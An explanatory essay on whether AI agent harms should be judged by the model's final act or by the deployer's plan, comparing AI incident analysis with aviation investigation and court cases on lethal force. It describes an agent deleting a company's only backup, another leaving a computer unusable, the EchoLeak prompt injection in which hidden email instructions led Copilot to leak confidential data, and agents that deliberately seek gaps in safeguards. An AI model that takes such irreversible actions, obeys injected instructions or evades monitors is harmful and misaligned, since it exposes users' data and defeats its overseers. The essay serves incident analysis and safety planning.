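# Judging AI harms by the deployment plan rather than the model's final act

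## The final act and the plan behind it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or an email account. When an agent does harm, reviewers can focus on the model's last action or on how people defined, equipped and supervised its work. Accident investigators have argued over a similar choice for decades, and courts have long faced it when judging the use of force.

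In a hypothetical case, a small company's file server is almost full, and an administrator tells an agent to free some disk space. The agent lists the largest folders, picks one that nobody has opened for months and deletes it. The folder held the only backup of the customer database. A week later the database fails, and the company cannot restore it.

The model acted badly in this case, and the company also planned badly. The agent could have asked before deleting a folder with "backup" in its name, as a careful person with the same instruction would have done. The administrator set no limits on what the agent could delete, the agent's account could erase anything on the server, and nobody was watching.

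*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts a similar incident from 2024. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent to connect to a desktop computer on the local network, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent went on to change the computer's system and left the machine unusable.

### What a deployment plan contains

The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that sets the agent to work. A laboratory is its own deployer when it runs its model internally or in tests. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same distinction. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service, while a "deployer" uses one under its own authority.

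The final act is the model's own action that directly causes the harm, which in the backup case is the deletion. The deployment plan is the set of decisions the deployer makes, before and during the work, about scope, resources and supervision.

Scope is what the agent is for, what it may touch and what it must leave alone. Judging it means asking which folders the administrator ruled out, whether a technical control enforced that limit or only a sentence in the instructions, and whether the job needed an agent at all, when a fixed script could have emptied the temporary files. Written limits are weak protection on their own. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents keep to stated boundaries under pressure to reach a goal, found no consistent overall difference in violations between casually and formally worded limits. The comparison used only 30 tasks per condition, so wording may still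 matter somewhat, but the paper advises against using it as a substitute for containment, monitoring and review.

Resources are the access, tools, staff, time and tested equipment that the deployer provides. A deployer can give an agent too much access and the staff working with it too little time. A reviewer would ask whether the agent's account could delete files or only read them, and whether anyone had ever tried to restore the database from its backup. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wants companies to ask such questions in advance. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists factors that determine how bad a failure could be, including whether the agent can modify data and whether its actions can easily be reversed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also argues that the scope of an agent's permissions determines how much damage its capabilities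 can do.

Supervision means the people and automatic monitors that watch the agent and can stop it. The main questions are which actions needed a person's approval, whether the request would have reached that person before the deletion, and whether the person would have known enough to refuse. Adding approvals does not always help. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that constant requests lead to habit and fatigue, and argue for placing checks just before consequential steps that are hard to reverse.

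Outsiders often cannot tell whether such checks exist. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents on agent systems. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, checkpoint placement in 6, and a means of recovery in 2. The sample was not representative, and companies may have controls they do not publish.

Safeguard is a broader term for any measure outside the model's own judgement that prevents, blocks or limits a harmful act. Examples include a permission setting and a person who can halt the agent.

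### Cause, prevention and responsibility

People who disagree about whether the model or the plan was at fault are often answering different questions:

- What caused the harm?
- What change would best prevent the next one?
- Who should answer for it?

The causes of the data loss include the deletion, the broad permissions and the lack of a second copy. The company would still have its data if any one of these causes had been removed, so looking for a single cause can't settle whether to judge the harm by the final act or by the plan.

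Prevention depends on what people can change and how easily. The company cannot retrain the model, but it can within hours revoke the agent's permission to delete. The developer usually has no control over the permissions its customers grant, but it can train the model to check before deleting, which would benefit every customer.

Responsibility depends on people's duties and what they knew. Suppose the administrator had asked for a second backup and a manager had refused. The manager would be more responsible for the deletion, even though the administrator wrote the instruction that led to it. The model cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so some person or organisation has to be held responsible. How to divide that responsibility between developer and deployer remains an open question.

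The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international standards for investigating aviation accidents. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the sole objective of an investigation is to help prevent future accidents. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) states that any proceedings about blame or liability must be separate from the investigation.

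*It is time to talk about people*, an article on health care, summarises a related distinction made by the psychologist James Reason. The "person approach" blames whoever was closest to the error, while the "system approach" considers all the factors that contributed. Reason argues for the system approach on the premise that people make mistakes even in the best organisations. His argument applies only partly to AI agents. A hospital that disciplines one nurse learns little about the others, whereas a developer that finds a fault in one copy of a model has found it in every copy. The final act can therefore be evidence of misalignment, a tendency of the model itself to act against what its developer or user intends, and that tendency would remain if other companies deployed the model under different plans.

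When a review takes place before deployment rather than after an incident, there is no final act to examine. The reviewer has only the plan and whatever tests suggest about how the model will behave. IMDA describes such a review at Dayos, a business software company that built an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and would presumably include deleting the only backup of some data.

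Advance reviews can only test for failures that someone has thought of, so *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also calls for better analysis after incidents. But hindsight distorts that analysis, because once harm has happened, a reviewer can always name a safeguard that would have stopped it. A fair judgement of the plan has to consider what the deployer knew, or should have known, at the time.

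### How investigators classify causes

An investigator's starting assumptions about how accidents happen influence what the investigation finds, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns. Aviation's answer was a checklist that makes investigators look beyond the cockpit. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, set out a scheme, usually shortened to HFACS, that they first developed from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. It has four levels, which run backwards from the crash:

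- Unsafe acts are what the crew did. They divide into errors, such as a missed checklist item, and violations, which are wilful departures from the rules.
- Preconditions are the circumstances that made the act more likely, such as fatigue or poor communication in the cockpit.
- Unsafe supervision covers the decisions of those directly in charge. An example is sending two inexperienced pilots together into known bad weather at night.
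- Organisational influences come from the top, for instance a budget cut that reduces training and flying time.

Shappell and Wiegmann apply this to an airliner that crashed into the Potomac River in Washington in January 1982. The captain committed an unsafe act by taking off in icing conditions with too little thrust, after repeatedly dismissing the first officer's warnings that the engine instruments looked wrong. But a domineering captain and a junior co-pilot are a known bad combination, and someone had paired them. Shappell and Wiegmann suggest that the pairing was perhaps equally responsible, though they concede that the official report did not specifically address it. They deny that looking at decisions made above the crew excuses the crew, but argue that remedies "might lie higher within the system".

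Some acts cannot be classified without examining how management treated earlier ones. HFACS distinguishes an exceptional violation, which is out of character and which management does not condone, from a routine one, which is habitual and which supervisors tolerate. Two pilots might break the same rule in the same way, but the classification would depend on what their supervisors had tolerated before. Similarly, an AI agent's violation would count as routine if the agent had ignored a restriction for weeks while its deployer read the logs and did nothing.

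Ezell and colleagues adapted this kind of analysis to AI agents. Their framework has three categories of cause, and for each they list the information an investigator would need to test it.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Choices in training and design that stay the same across uses | The software around the model fails to filter out malicious instructions | System documentation, change logs, records from each software component |
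| Contextual factors | The task, tools and information in a particular deployment | The agent has more access than its task needs | User instructions, outside material the agent received, tool permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Visible failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | A coding agent overlooks part of a program and plans to build it again | The model's written reasoning, its outputs and its actions |

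The model's written reasoning and actions can help with all three categories. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do. In their account, cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm but result from system and contextual factors, much as unsafe acts do in HFACS.

Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed it. The system factor was software that caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own, or it may have identified them as malicious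 and complied anyway. Which of these happened matters most for judging the final act, but it cannot be determined from public information. The model's written reasoning might show which it was, although such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its output.

Evidence about the final act can also disappear. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. An investigator who starts late may have little except the plan to examine.

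The framework covers supervision in less detail. It includes excessive access under contextual factors, but it has no separate heading for a missing approval step or an overworked reviewer, although HFACS has separate levels for supervision and organisation. Later work has started to address this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, uses the same three categories and also covers whether human oversight was in place and functioning. Sidhu and colleagues want deployers to preserve records of oversight structures and approval procedures, so that investigators can see whether management decisions contributed.

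### A simple model of expected harm

Classification identifies the causes but gives no sense of how much each one matters. A rough formula helps with that:

**expected harms = number of runs × chance of a harmful act per run × chance that safeguards fail to stop it**

In a hypothetical deployment, a company runs an agent 10,000 times. The agent attempts a harmful act in 1 run in 1,000, and the safeguards miss 1 attempt in 10. The expected number of harms is 10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1.

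Suppose the developer improves the model so that it attempts a harmful act in only 1 run in 10,000. Expected harms fall to 0.1. If the deployer instead improves the safeguards so that they miss only 1 attempt in 100, expected harms also fall to 0.1. Since both improvements have the same effect, the choice between them depends on which is cheaper, quicker or more certain. Doing both would reduce expected harms to 0.01.

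Chemical engineers use the same calculation, which they call layer of protection analysis. According to teaching material from Purdue University, they multiply the yearly frequency of an initiating event, such as a failed valve, by the chance that each protective layer fails. Engineers call that chance the "probability of failure on demand". Chambers (2020) uses the term for automatic safety systems in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*.

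The layers in that method have to be independent. Similarly, the two improvements have equal effect only if changing one chance doesn't change the other, and this condition might not hold. Suppose that of the ten harmful acts in 10,000 runs, nine are crude ones that the monitor always catches and one is a quiet deletion that it always misses. The expected number of data losses is still one. If the developer trains away the nine crude acts, the chance of a harmful act falls to a tenth of what it was, but the company still loses its data once because the monitor misses the remaining act.

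Deliberate evasion would break the condition more thoroughly. Reason pictured safety barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes line up by chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the metaphor stresses randomness rather than deliberate action. An agent that looks for a way around a restriction is searching for the holes, so a failure rate measured on accidental errors would be too low.

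More than one party can also affect the same chance. An agent without permission to delete files will attempt fewer harmful deletions that could succeed, so the deployer's choices affect the middle term as well as the last one. The deployer also decides the number of runs. *ScopeBench* similarly says that its scores describe a model together with the software that runs it, not the model alone.

The formula counts harms but ignores their severity, whereas the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If a company confined its agent to a folder of temporary files, the agent might make just as many mistaken deletions as before, but none of them would erase the customer database.

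## The Gibraltar shootings and the duty to plan an operation with care

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have complied with the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 protects the right to life. When soldiers or police kill someone, the Court examines how the authorities planned the operation as well as what the person who fired did. The leading case is *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). The Court excused four soldiers who had shot three people dead in Gibraltar, but found the United Kingdom in breach of Article 2 because of how the authorities had run the operation.

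### What happened in Gibraltar

By early 1988 the British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities knew that the Provisional IRA, an armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, was planning an attack on Gibraltar, a British territory on the southern coast of Spain. They expected a car bomb at a changing of the guard on 8 March. The Gibraltar police asked for military help, and the Ministry of Defence sent soldiers from the Special Air Service (SAS), a special forces regiment. Their written instructions were to help the police arrest the suspects. They could open fire only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was about to endanger life and there was no other way to prevent it.

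At midnight on 5 March, officials briefed the soldiers, the police and the surveillance team. They named the suspects as Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage. McCann and Farrell had convictions for explosives offences, and Savage was reputedly an expert bomb-maker. The officials thought the suspects would almost certainly be armed, would probably use a radio-controlled bomb, and might set it off if confronted. They thought the group was unlikely to park a car without a bomb first to reserve a space. The police who attended remembered hearing that the bomb might have a timer instead. The soldiers left convinced that it would be a "button job", a bomb that a suspect could set off by pressing a button.

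On Sunday 6 March, two days before the expected attack, a man parked a white Renault close to where the guard assembled. Surveillance officers didn't identify him as Savage until more than an hour later. A detective was watching for the suspects at the Spanish border post, but the Spanish officers apparently showed him passports only from cars carrying two men and a woman, so the check would have missed a man driving alone. McCann and Farrell crossed the border on foot at about 14:30. The three met and stood looking at the Renault. The police nearly ordered an arrest but held back because the suspects might have been on reconnaissance and might return to the car.

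The suspects later walked past the car again and headed north. Soldier G, a bomb-disposal adviser, then looked at the Renault from the outside for less than two minutes. He saw a rusty aerial on a newish car and reported a "suspect car bomb", meaning that he could not rule one out. But Soldier D, one of the soldiers on the street, testified that his commander had told him there was a bomb in the car. Soldier A, also on the street, believed this "100 per cent". At 15:40 the police commissioner signed a form handing control to the military.

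Savage then split off from the other two. Soldiers A and B followed McCann and Farrell. McCann looked back, seemed to recognise the threat and moved his hand across his body. Soldier A thought he was reaching for a detonator and shot him, then shot Farrell, who had moved towards her handbag. Soldier B fired at both. Seconds later and a short distance away, Savage spun round and moved his arm towards his pocket, and Soldiers C and D shot him. Eight bullets hit Farrell, five hit McCann and sixteen hit Savage.

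A police siren may have set off the shootings. The commissioner wanted a police car available after the arrests, and the controller recalled one without knowing why it was needed. Its crew, stuck in traffic, switched on the siren and drove past the suspects just as the soldiers were closing in. Most witnesses heard the siren before the shots.

The authorities were right that there was a plot, but almost every detail that led the soldiers to shoot was wrong. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and the Renault contained no bomb. Keys in Farrell's handbag eventually led the Spanish police to a car in Marbella with 64 kg of Semtex in the boot. The device had two timers, but nobody had connected it yet.

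A Gibraltar inquest jury heard 79 witnesses and decided by nine votes to two that the killings were lawful. At that time, the European Commission of Human Rights (unrelated to the EU's European Commission) examined complaints before they reached the Court. It found by eleven votes to six that there had been no breach.

### How the Court judged the soldiers

Article 2 permits force that may kill only when it is "absolutely necessary" for one of a few purposes, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. The European Court of Human Rights treats this as a stricter test than "necessary in a democratic society", which it applies to limits on rights such as free expression. The force must be strictly proportionate to its purpose.

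In paragraph 150 of the judgment, the Court said it must consider all the circumstances surrounding the actions of the person who fires, including "the planning and control of the actions under examination". In paragraph 194, it set out two separate tests. The first is whether the soldiers' force was strictly proportionate to the aim of protecting people. The second is whether the authorities planned and ran the operation in a way that made deadly force as unlikely as they could.

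The Court also explained, in paragraph 173, that it was not assessing anyone's criminal responsibility. It had to decide whether the United Kingdom had met its obligations, so it could add together the failings of several people without finding any particular soldier or commander guilty of a crime. It found no convincing evidence for the families' claim that the authorities had secretly planned to kill the suspects, so the case was about whether the authorities had taken enough care.

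The Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot to stop a bomb from going off. It held that force can be justified when it rests on an honest belief "perceived, for good reasons, to be valid at the time", even if the belief turns out to be wrong. The Court reasoned that a harsher rule would place an unrealistic burden on law enforcement officers and might lead to some of their deaths. All nineteen judges agreed that the soldiers' actions did not in themselves breach Article 2.

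If the Court had looked only at the final seconds, as some American courts did in police shooting cases before *Barnes v. Felix*, it would have stopped after clearing the soldiers. But an honest belief needs good reasons behind it, and the soldiers' reasons came largely from their superiors, who could not excuse themselves with a belief they had helped to create. Both groups acted for the state, so clearing the soldiers did not settle whether the state was responsible for the deaths. The families made a version of this argument, saying that a criminal court might well have acquitted soldiers who honestly believed false information. An AI model can also act on false information that people have given it, as in Anthropic's security tests that reached real companies.

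### What was wrong with the plan

The Court started with the decision to let the suspects into Gibraltar. The authorities had their photographs and aliases, a surveillance team at the border and an arrest group nearby. The government replied that it might not have had enough evidence to hold and try them, and that releasing them would have shown the IRA how much the authorities knew. The Court thought the danger to the people of Gibraltar outweighed the risk of a failed prosecution. If the authorities believed the suspects were bringing in a bomb, letting them enter was a "serious miscalculation".

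The Court accepted that each assumption in the briefing was a possible hypothesis, given past experience of the IRA and the limited intelligence available. But it criticised the authorities for not allowing enough for other possibilities. The parade was two days away, so the three might equally have been on reconnaissance. McCann and Farrell were strolling towards the border, and were perhaps unlikely to be ready at that moment to kill a large number of civilians.

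The phrase "button job" also left out steps needed to set off the bomb. An expert called by the families told the inquest that a bomber would normally have to turn on the transmitter, turn on its encoder and then press a third button. The bomber could leave the first two switched on, but that risked running down the batteries or setting off the bomb by accident. The Court thought the authorities must have known this.

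The judges found it "disquieting" that Soldier G's suspicion had reached the soldiers as a definite finding. The authorities had passed on a series of working hypotheses as certainties, "thereby making the use of lethal force almost unavoidable".

A hypothetical calculation gives an idea of how much uncertainty this can hide. Suppose each of the following was 70% likely:

- The car contained a bomb.
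- The suspect facing the soldier had a transmitter.
- The transmitter was ready to work at one press.
- The suspect would press it if challenged.

If these four claims were independent, the probability that all were true would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, but a soldier who has heard each one stated as fact will put it at 100%.

The soldiers' training made such errors more dangerous, because they had learned to keep shooting, once they opened fire, until the suspect was dead. The Court connected this training to the poor briefing. Because the authorities knew that the soldiers would shoot to kill if they fired, they had to take "the greatest of care" in evaluating information before giving it to them. The Court also criticised the soldiers' "reflex action" as less cautious than a democratic society should expect from law enforcement, and counted this as a failure by the authorities.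 The evidence on training was incomplete because government secrecy certificates had prevented the inquest from examining the training in detail.

The Court was "not persuaded" that the killings had been absolutely necessary, given the decision to let the suspects enter Gibraltar, the failure to allow for error and the automatic use of lethal force. It found a breach by ten votes to nine. It awarded the families some legal costs but no damages, because the three suspects had been intending to plant a bomb.

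### The dissent and the danger of hindsight

The nine dissenting judges, including the Court's president, Rolv Ryssdal, agreed that the Court should closely examine how the planning affected the right to life, but thought the planning had been good enough. Their main warning was that the Court should "studiously resist" the temptations of hindsight. The authorities had to decide with incomplete information, against people who were trying to hide their intentions. The dissenters thought it unfair to blame a planner just because another course would have turned out better. A critic has to show that the planner should have preferred the other course in the circumstances known at the time.

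The dissenting judges applied this standard to each fault the majority had found. At the border, the police might not have had enough evidence to hold the suspects, and turning them back would have left the IRA free to try again, knowing the authorities were ready. The judges disputed that the suspects were "equally" likely to be on reconnaissance, because the senior military adviser had testified that, according to the intelligence, the IRA had already finished it. They also considered a radio-controlled bomb a realistic fear, since a car containing Semtex, detonators and a radio-control system had been found in Brussels only weeks earlier. The families' expert had accepted that a bomber could set up a transmitter to work at the press of one button.

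The dissenters argued that the soldiers would have done the same thing if they had heard the accurate version of Soldier G's report, because even a suspected bomb in the middle of a town justified the response. The hypothetical calculation partly supports them. A 24% chance of an explosion that would kill many people could still justify shooting if there were no other way to stop it.

The dissenters also thought "almost unavoidable" was wrong, because it ignored the role of chance. Without the siren, there was "every possibility" that the soldiers would have arrested McCann and Farrell without firing, and Savage might then have given no cause for alarm either. According to evidence at the inquest, SAS soldiers had arrested terrorists in the great majority of earlier cases. On training, the dissenters considered it highly dangerous to shoot merely to wound a suspect who might still be able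 to press a button.

The majority answered the hindsight objection at several points in its reasoning. It accepted that the intelligence could not have been complete, and it judged the soldiers and their superiors partly by what they had believed at the time. Most of its criticisms rest on things the authorities already knew that afternoon, not on the later discovery that the Renault was empty. They knew the date of the parade, and they had discussed the possibility of reconnaissance when they held off the first arrest. Soldier G had reported a suspect bomb, and his superiors knew how the soldiers would shoot. The authorities had also had "ample opportunity to plan", because they were warned well before the suspects arrived.

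This answer is most convincing on Soldier G's report, because passing on the doubt would have taken only a few words. A commander who kept the doubt in mind could have looked earlier for a safer way to make the arrest or had the car examined better, even if the dissenters are right that those words would have made no difference to a soldier three metres from McCann's moving hand. The answer is weaker on the border decision, because the majority never explained what the police should have done with the suspects after stopping them if there was too little evidence to hold them.

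The siren was bad luck, and without it all three might have survived. But it also showed how little margin the operation had. One ordinary police car, whose crew knew nothing about the planned arrests, may have been enough to turn them into killings. Planners can reasonably expect some interruption, even though they can't foresee every one.

### Where the duty stops

Two years later the European Court of Human Rights, in *Andronicou and Constantinou v. Cyprus* (1997), upheld a police plan that had ended in the death of the woman it was meant to save. On Christmas Eve 1993, Lefteris Andronicou was armed with a shotgun and holding his fiancée, Elsie Constantinou, captive in their flat. The police negotiated for most of the day. He said he would let her go around midnight and then kill himself. She kept shouting that he was going to kill her, and the police came to believe he meant to kill her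 at midnight.

The authorities sent in a special police unit. The plan was for a negotiator to telephone Andronicou to distract him while officers fired tear gas, broke down the door and seized him. The planners rejected stun grenades, which might have injured the couple and given Andronicou time to react. The officers carried machine guns with lights attached, and had orders to fire only if Constantinou's life or their own lives were in danger. When they broke in, Andronicou shot the first officer and then Constantinou. Two other officers, believing that Andronicou still had a loaded gun, fired 29 rounds in a small, dark room. Andronicou died, and two of the police bullets killed Constantinou.

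The Court found no breach, by five votes to four. It would not use hindsight to compare other tactics, such as drugging Andronicou's food earlier in the day. The police had negotiated until the last moment, senior officers had approved the assault as a last resort, and the orders on shooting were clear. The Court also thought it important that the officers, unlike the soldiers in Gibraltar, had been told accurately that further weapons "could not be excluded". It took these words as a warning to be very careful.

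Judge Pekkanen, dissenting, thought that even this warning had no evidence to support it and had made the officers more likely to shoot. Judge Palm, also dissenting, objected to the decision to send officers armed with machine guns and trained to kill when they felt in danger into a small room with the hostage. She thought the risk to the couple was foreseeable.

Six judges sat in both *McCann* and the Cypriot case, and four of them changed sides. Palm and Pekkanen had dissented in *McCann* because they thought the planning adequate, but they found a breach in the Cypriot case. Valticos and Mifsud Bonnici found a breach in *McCann* but not in the Cypriot case. All four accepted the same general principles, so they disagreed over how to apply them. The burden of persuasion may also have mattered. In *McCann* the Court was "not persuaded" that the killings had been necessary, whereas in the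 Cypriot case it held that nobody had shown the planning to be inadequate. In a close case, the outcome could depend on whether the reviewer expects the planner to prove that the plan was careful or the critic to prove that it was not.

In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights divided an operation into parts and judged them separately. In October 2002, more than 40 Chechen separatists took over 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. They rigged the building with explosives and placed 18 suicide bombers among the audience. On the third morning, Russian security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system and stormed the building. More than 730 hostages got out. By the end of that year, investigators had counted 129 deaths, most of them not from gunshots. The Russian government blamed illness and the strain of the siege. The Court found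 it "unthinkable" that 125 people had died almost simultaneously for such reasons, and concluded that the gas was a primary cause of many of the deaths.

The Court, in reasoning reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, gave the authorities considerable freedom over the decision to storm the building. The siege had taken them by surprise, they did not control the inside of the building, and they had good reason to fear a massacre. The judges also accepted the use of gas because, although dangerous, it made an explosion less likely and left the hostages a high chance of survival if the rescue went well.

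They examined the rescue itself much more strictly. The authorities had had about two days to prepare for it, they controlled the area outside the theatre, and they had always expected large numbers of casualties. The Court stated the principle in general terms: "the more predictable a hazard, the greater the obligation to protect against it". The rescue plan fell well short:

- It prepared for blast and gunshot wounds, so the extra hospital staff were mostly surgeons rather than specialists in poisoning.
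- Most medics did not know about the gas until they saw its effects. The Court accepted that secrecy mattered before the assault, but saw no good reason to keep silent once the gas was in use.
- The mass evacuation began more than an hour after the release of the gas, although longer exposure made it more deadly.
- Some victims lay on their backs, where they could choke. One bus had a single paramedic for 22 people in critical condition.
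- One hospital received 213 victims within half an hour, while the hospital nearest to the theatre took far fewer than planned.

The Court found a breach in the rescue, but not in the assault or the use of gas. DIPublico's *Important Cases Against Russia before the European Court* reports that the decision was unanimous. The judges could not determine which victims would have survived with better care, and they did not try to decide which officials were to blame. They asked only whether the state as a whole had taken all feasible precautions.

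The Russian authorities had destroyed all the working papers of the group that ran the operation, so nobody could establish when the group had decided to use the gas or how long it had had to consider the side effects. The Court may draw conclusions against a government that withholds crucial evidence. A reviewer of AI incidents would face the same difficulty if a deployer had kept no record of its decisions. Sidhu and colleagues want records preserved to avoid this problem.

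*Finogenov* also repeats two general limits on the duty to protect life. The duty arises only if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to life and had some control over the situation. It must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them, since people are unpredictable and authorities must choose how to use their resources.

Those limits are harder to apply when planners can foresee trouble in general but not the particular confrontation. In *Giuliani and Gaggio v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered a death at the G8 summit in Genoa in July 2001. A jeep carrying three carabinieri, members of Italy's military police, stalled during violent clashes, and one of them shot dead a demonstrator, Carlo Giuliani. The Court found no breach, by thirteen votes to four on the use of lethal force but only ten to seven on the planning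 of the police operation, according to Statewatch's *ECHR* page. The Human Rights Law Centre's *State has a Positive Obligation to Protect Life* notes that the judges disagreed about whether a state bears a higher responsibility when it knows that a large, high-risk demonstration is coming.

In both *McCann* and *Giuliani*, the judges agreed more about the shooting than about the planning. Such disagreement is a drawback of reviewing plans, which involve many earlier decisions, each with an alternative that somebody can imagine. The Moscow rescue was easier to judge because its faults were concrete, such as missing medics and late information, and because the authorities had the time and control to prevent them.

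### Questions for a reviewer

The Convention binds states, so these cases do not impose a legal duty on a company that runs AI agents. They do suggest an order of questions for reviewing harm by a soldier, a police officer or an AI agent:

1. What did the person or agent believe when it acted, and were there good reasons for that belief?
2. Who supplied the information behind it, and did they pass on their doubts?
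3. What did the planners know, or should they have known, before anyone knew the outcome?
4. How much time did they have, and how much of the situation did they control?
5. What had they arranged in case their main assumption was wrong?
6. Did they take extra care where they knew that a mistake would be deadly or impossible to reverse?
7. Was there a feasible alternative that they should have preferred at the time?

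## Barnes v. Felix and the seconds before a police shooting

Until May 2025, federal courts in Texas reviewing a police shooting could consider only whether the officer was in danger at the moment of firing, whereas the European Court of Human Rights had also considered the planning behind the Gibraltar shootings. The US Supreme Court ended this restriction in *Barnes v. Felix*, but its ruling addressed how far back in time a court may look, not whose decisions it should examine.

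### The traffic stop

On 28 April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a toll road outside Houston, heard a radio alert about a Toyota with unpaid tolls and pulled it over. The driver, 24-year-old Ashtian Barnes, said that he didn't have his licence with him and that his girlfriend had rented the car. According to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that Fomby and Fomby (2026) wrote as lawyers for Barnes's mother, a different driver had run up the tolls. Felix repeatedly told Barnes to stop "digging around" in the car, and said he could smell marijuana. Barnes switched off the engine and opened the boot so that Felix could look for identification.

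Felix then ordered him out. Barnes opened the door but restarted the engine. The dashcam recording shows the tail lights coming on at about 2:45:48. A second later the car started to move and Felix drew his gun. He jumped onto the door sill and twice shouted at Barnes not to move. At 2:45:52 he fired the first of two shots into the car, though he could not see inside because his head was above the roof. Barnes managed to stop the car but was dead by the time other officers arrived.

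Investigators later found a loaded handgun under the driver's seat. The family's lawyers say nobody found drugs. Neither point helps decide whether Felix acted reasonably, because American courts judge an officer on what the officer knew at the time.

### The two-second rule

Barnes's mother sued Felix and Harris County under a federal civil rights statute. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable seizures, and courts treat excessive force during a stop or arrest as an unreasonable seizure.

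The trial judge had to apply the "moment of threat" rule of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Under that rule, judges identified the moment of danger that led to the shooting and asked whether a reasonable officer could have feared serious harm at that moment. If so, the shooting was lawful. The judge identified that moment as the two seconds between Felix stepping onto the sill and firing. Felix won because a reasonable officer clinging to a moving car could have feared serious harm. The judge could not consider how Felix had come to be on the car.

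The Fifth Circuit upheld the decision in 2024. Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote the ruling and a separate opinion criticising the rule he had applied. He said he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he had been free to consider the whole encounter.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the moment-of-threat rule. Earlier cases had told courts to consider the "totality of the circumstances", which a court cannot do with "chronological blinders" on. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that the moment of the shooting will often matter most, but that earlier events can show why a reasonable officer would see an ambiguous movement as threatening or as harmless.

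Her main example was *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), which the police had won. Officers shot a driver whose car had nearly stopped after a chase. A reasonable officer would have expected the chase to start again, because the driver had spent five minutes trying to outrun the police, sometimes at more than 100 miles per hour, and was still trying to get away. Someone who looked only at the moment of the shooting might think the danger was over.

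In *Plumhoff*, the earlier events were evidence of what an officer could reasonably believe when he fired. The Court in *Barnes* declined to decide a separate question, whether the Fourth Amendment allows courts to hold an officer's earlier mistake against him.

### When the officer creates the danger

Felix accepted that courts could look at earlier events, but argued that an officer does not lose the right to self-defence by making a mistake beforehand. The Supreme Court left open whether stepping onto the sill should count against him, because the lower courts had looked only at the two seconds before the shooting and had never considered the question.

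The appeals courts disagree about how to treat an officer's role in creating the danger. Higginbotham (2025) listed their positions in the Fifth Circuit's second ruling in *Barnes v. Felix*. The Sixth Circuit has said that force may be excessive when an officer "unreasonably places himself in harm's way". The Tenth considers whether an officer's reckless or deliberate conduct contributed to the need for force. The Ninth considers tactics but does not treat bad tactics alone as a violation. The Fourth held in 2005 that whether the officer acted reasonably in creating the danger was irrelevant.

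The Supreme Court had already rejected one strict answer in *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* (2017). Deputies were looking for a wanted man who they believed was armed. While others went to the front door of a house, two deputies searched the back, where Angel Mendez and his pregnant wife were living in a shack. The deputies had no warrant and did not knock. According to the ACLU's *County of Los Angeles v. Angel Mendez*, Mendez had been resting with a BB gun he used on rats, and as he got up the deputies saw a man with a gun and shot him and his wife. The officers' briefing had mentioned that a couple lived behind the house, but one of the two deputies did not remember hearing it.

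The Ninth Circuit thought the shooting was reasonable, since the deputies believed a man was about to shoot them, but it held them liable anyway under its "provocation rule". SCOTUSblog's *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* explains that this rule made an officer's otherwise reasonable force unreasonable if the officer had intentionally or recklessly provoked a violent confrontation and the provocation itself violated the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court rejected the rule 8–0, holding that an unlawful entry is a separate wrong that cannot turn a later, reasonable shooting into excessive force.

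The deputies could still owe damages for whatever harm the entry had caused. Nahmod (2017) reports in *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* that the justices sent that question back without deciding it. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that the unlawful entry had caused the shooting injuries in the legal sense, so the couple could recover for them. They had to prove that the entry caused the injuries, which the provocation rule had not required.

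Four justices who joined the *Barnes* ruling also signed a separate opinion by Justice Brett Kavanaugh about the dangers of traffic stops. When a driver pulls away, he wrote, an officer can let the car go, chase it, try to disable it or try to stop it by jumping on or reaching in. Each option could get somebody killed, and the officer has a few seconds to choose. If Kavanaugh is right, a bad outcome is weak evidence that the officer chose badly. But a police department can compare the same four options years before any stop and tell its officers which to use. His argument for leniency towards the officer is a much weaker defence of a department that left the choice to the officer.

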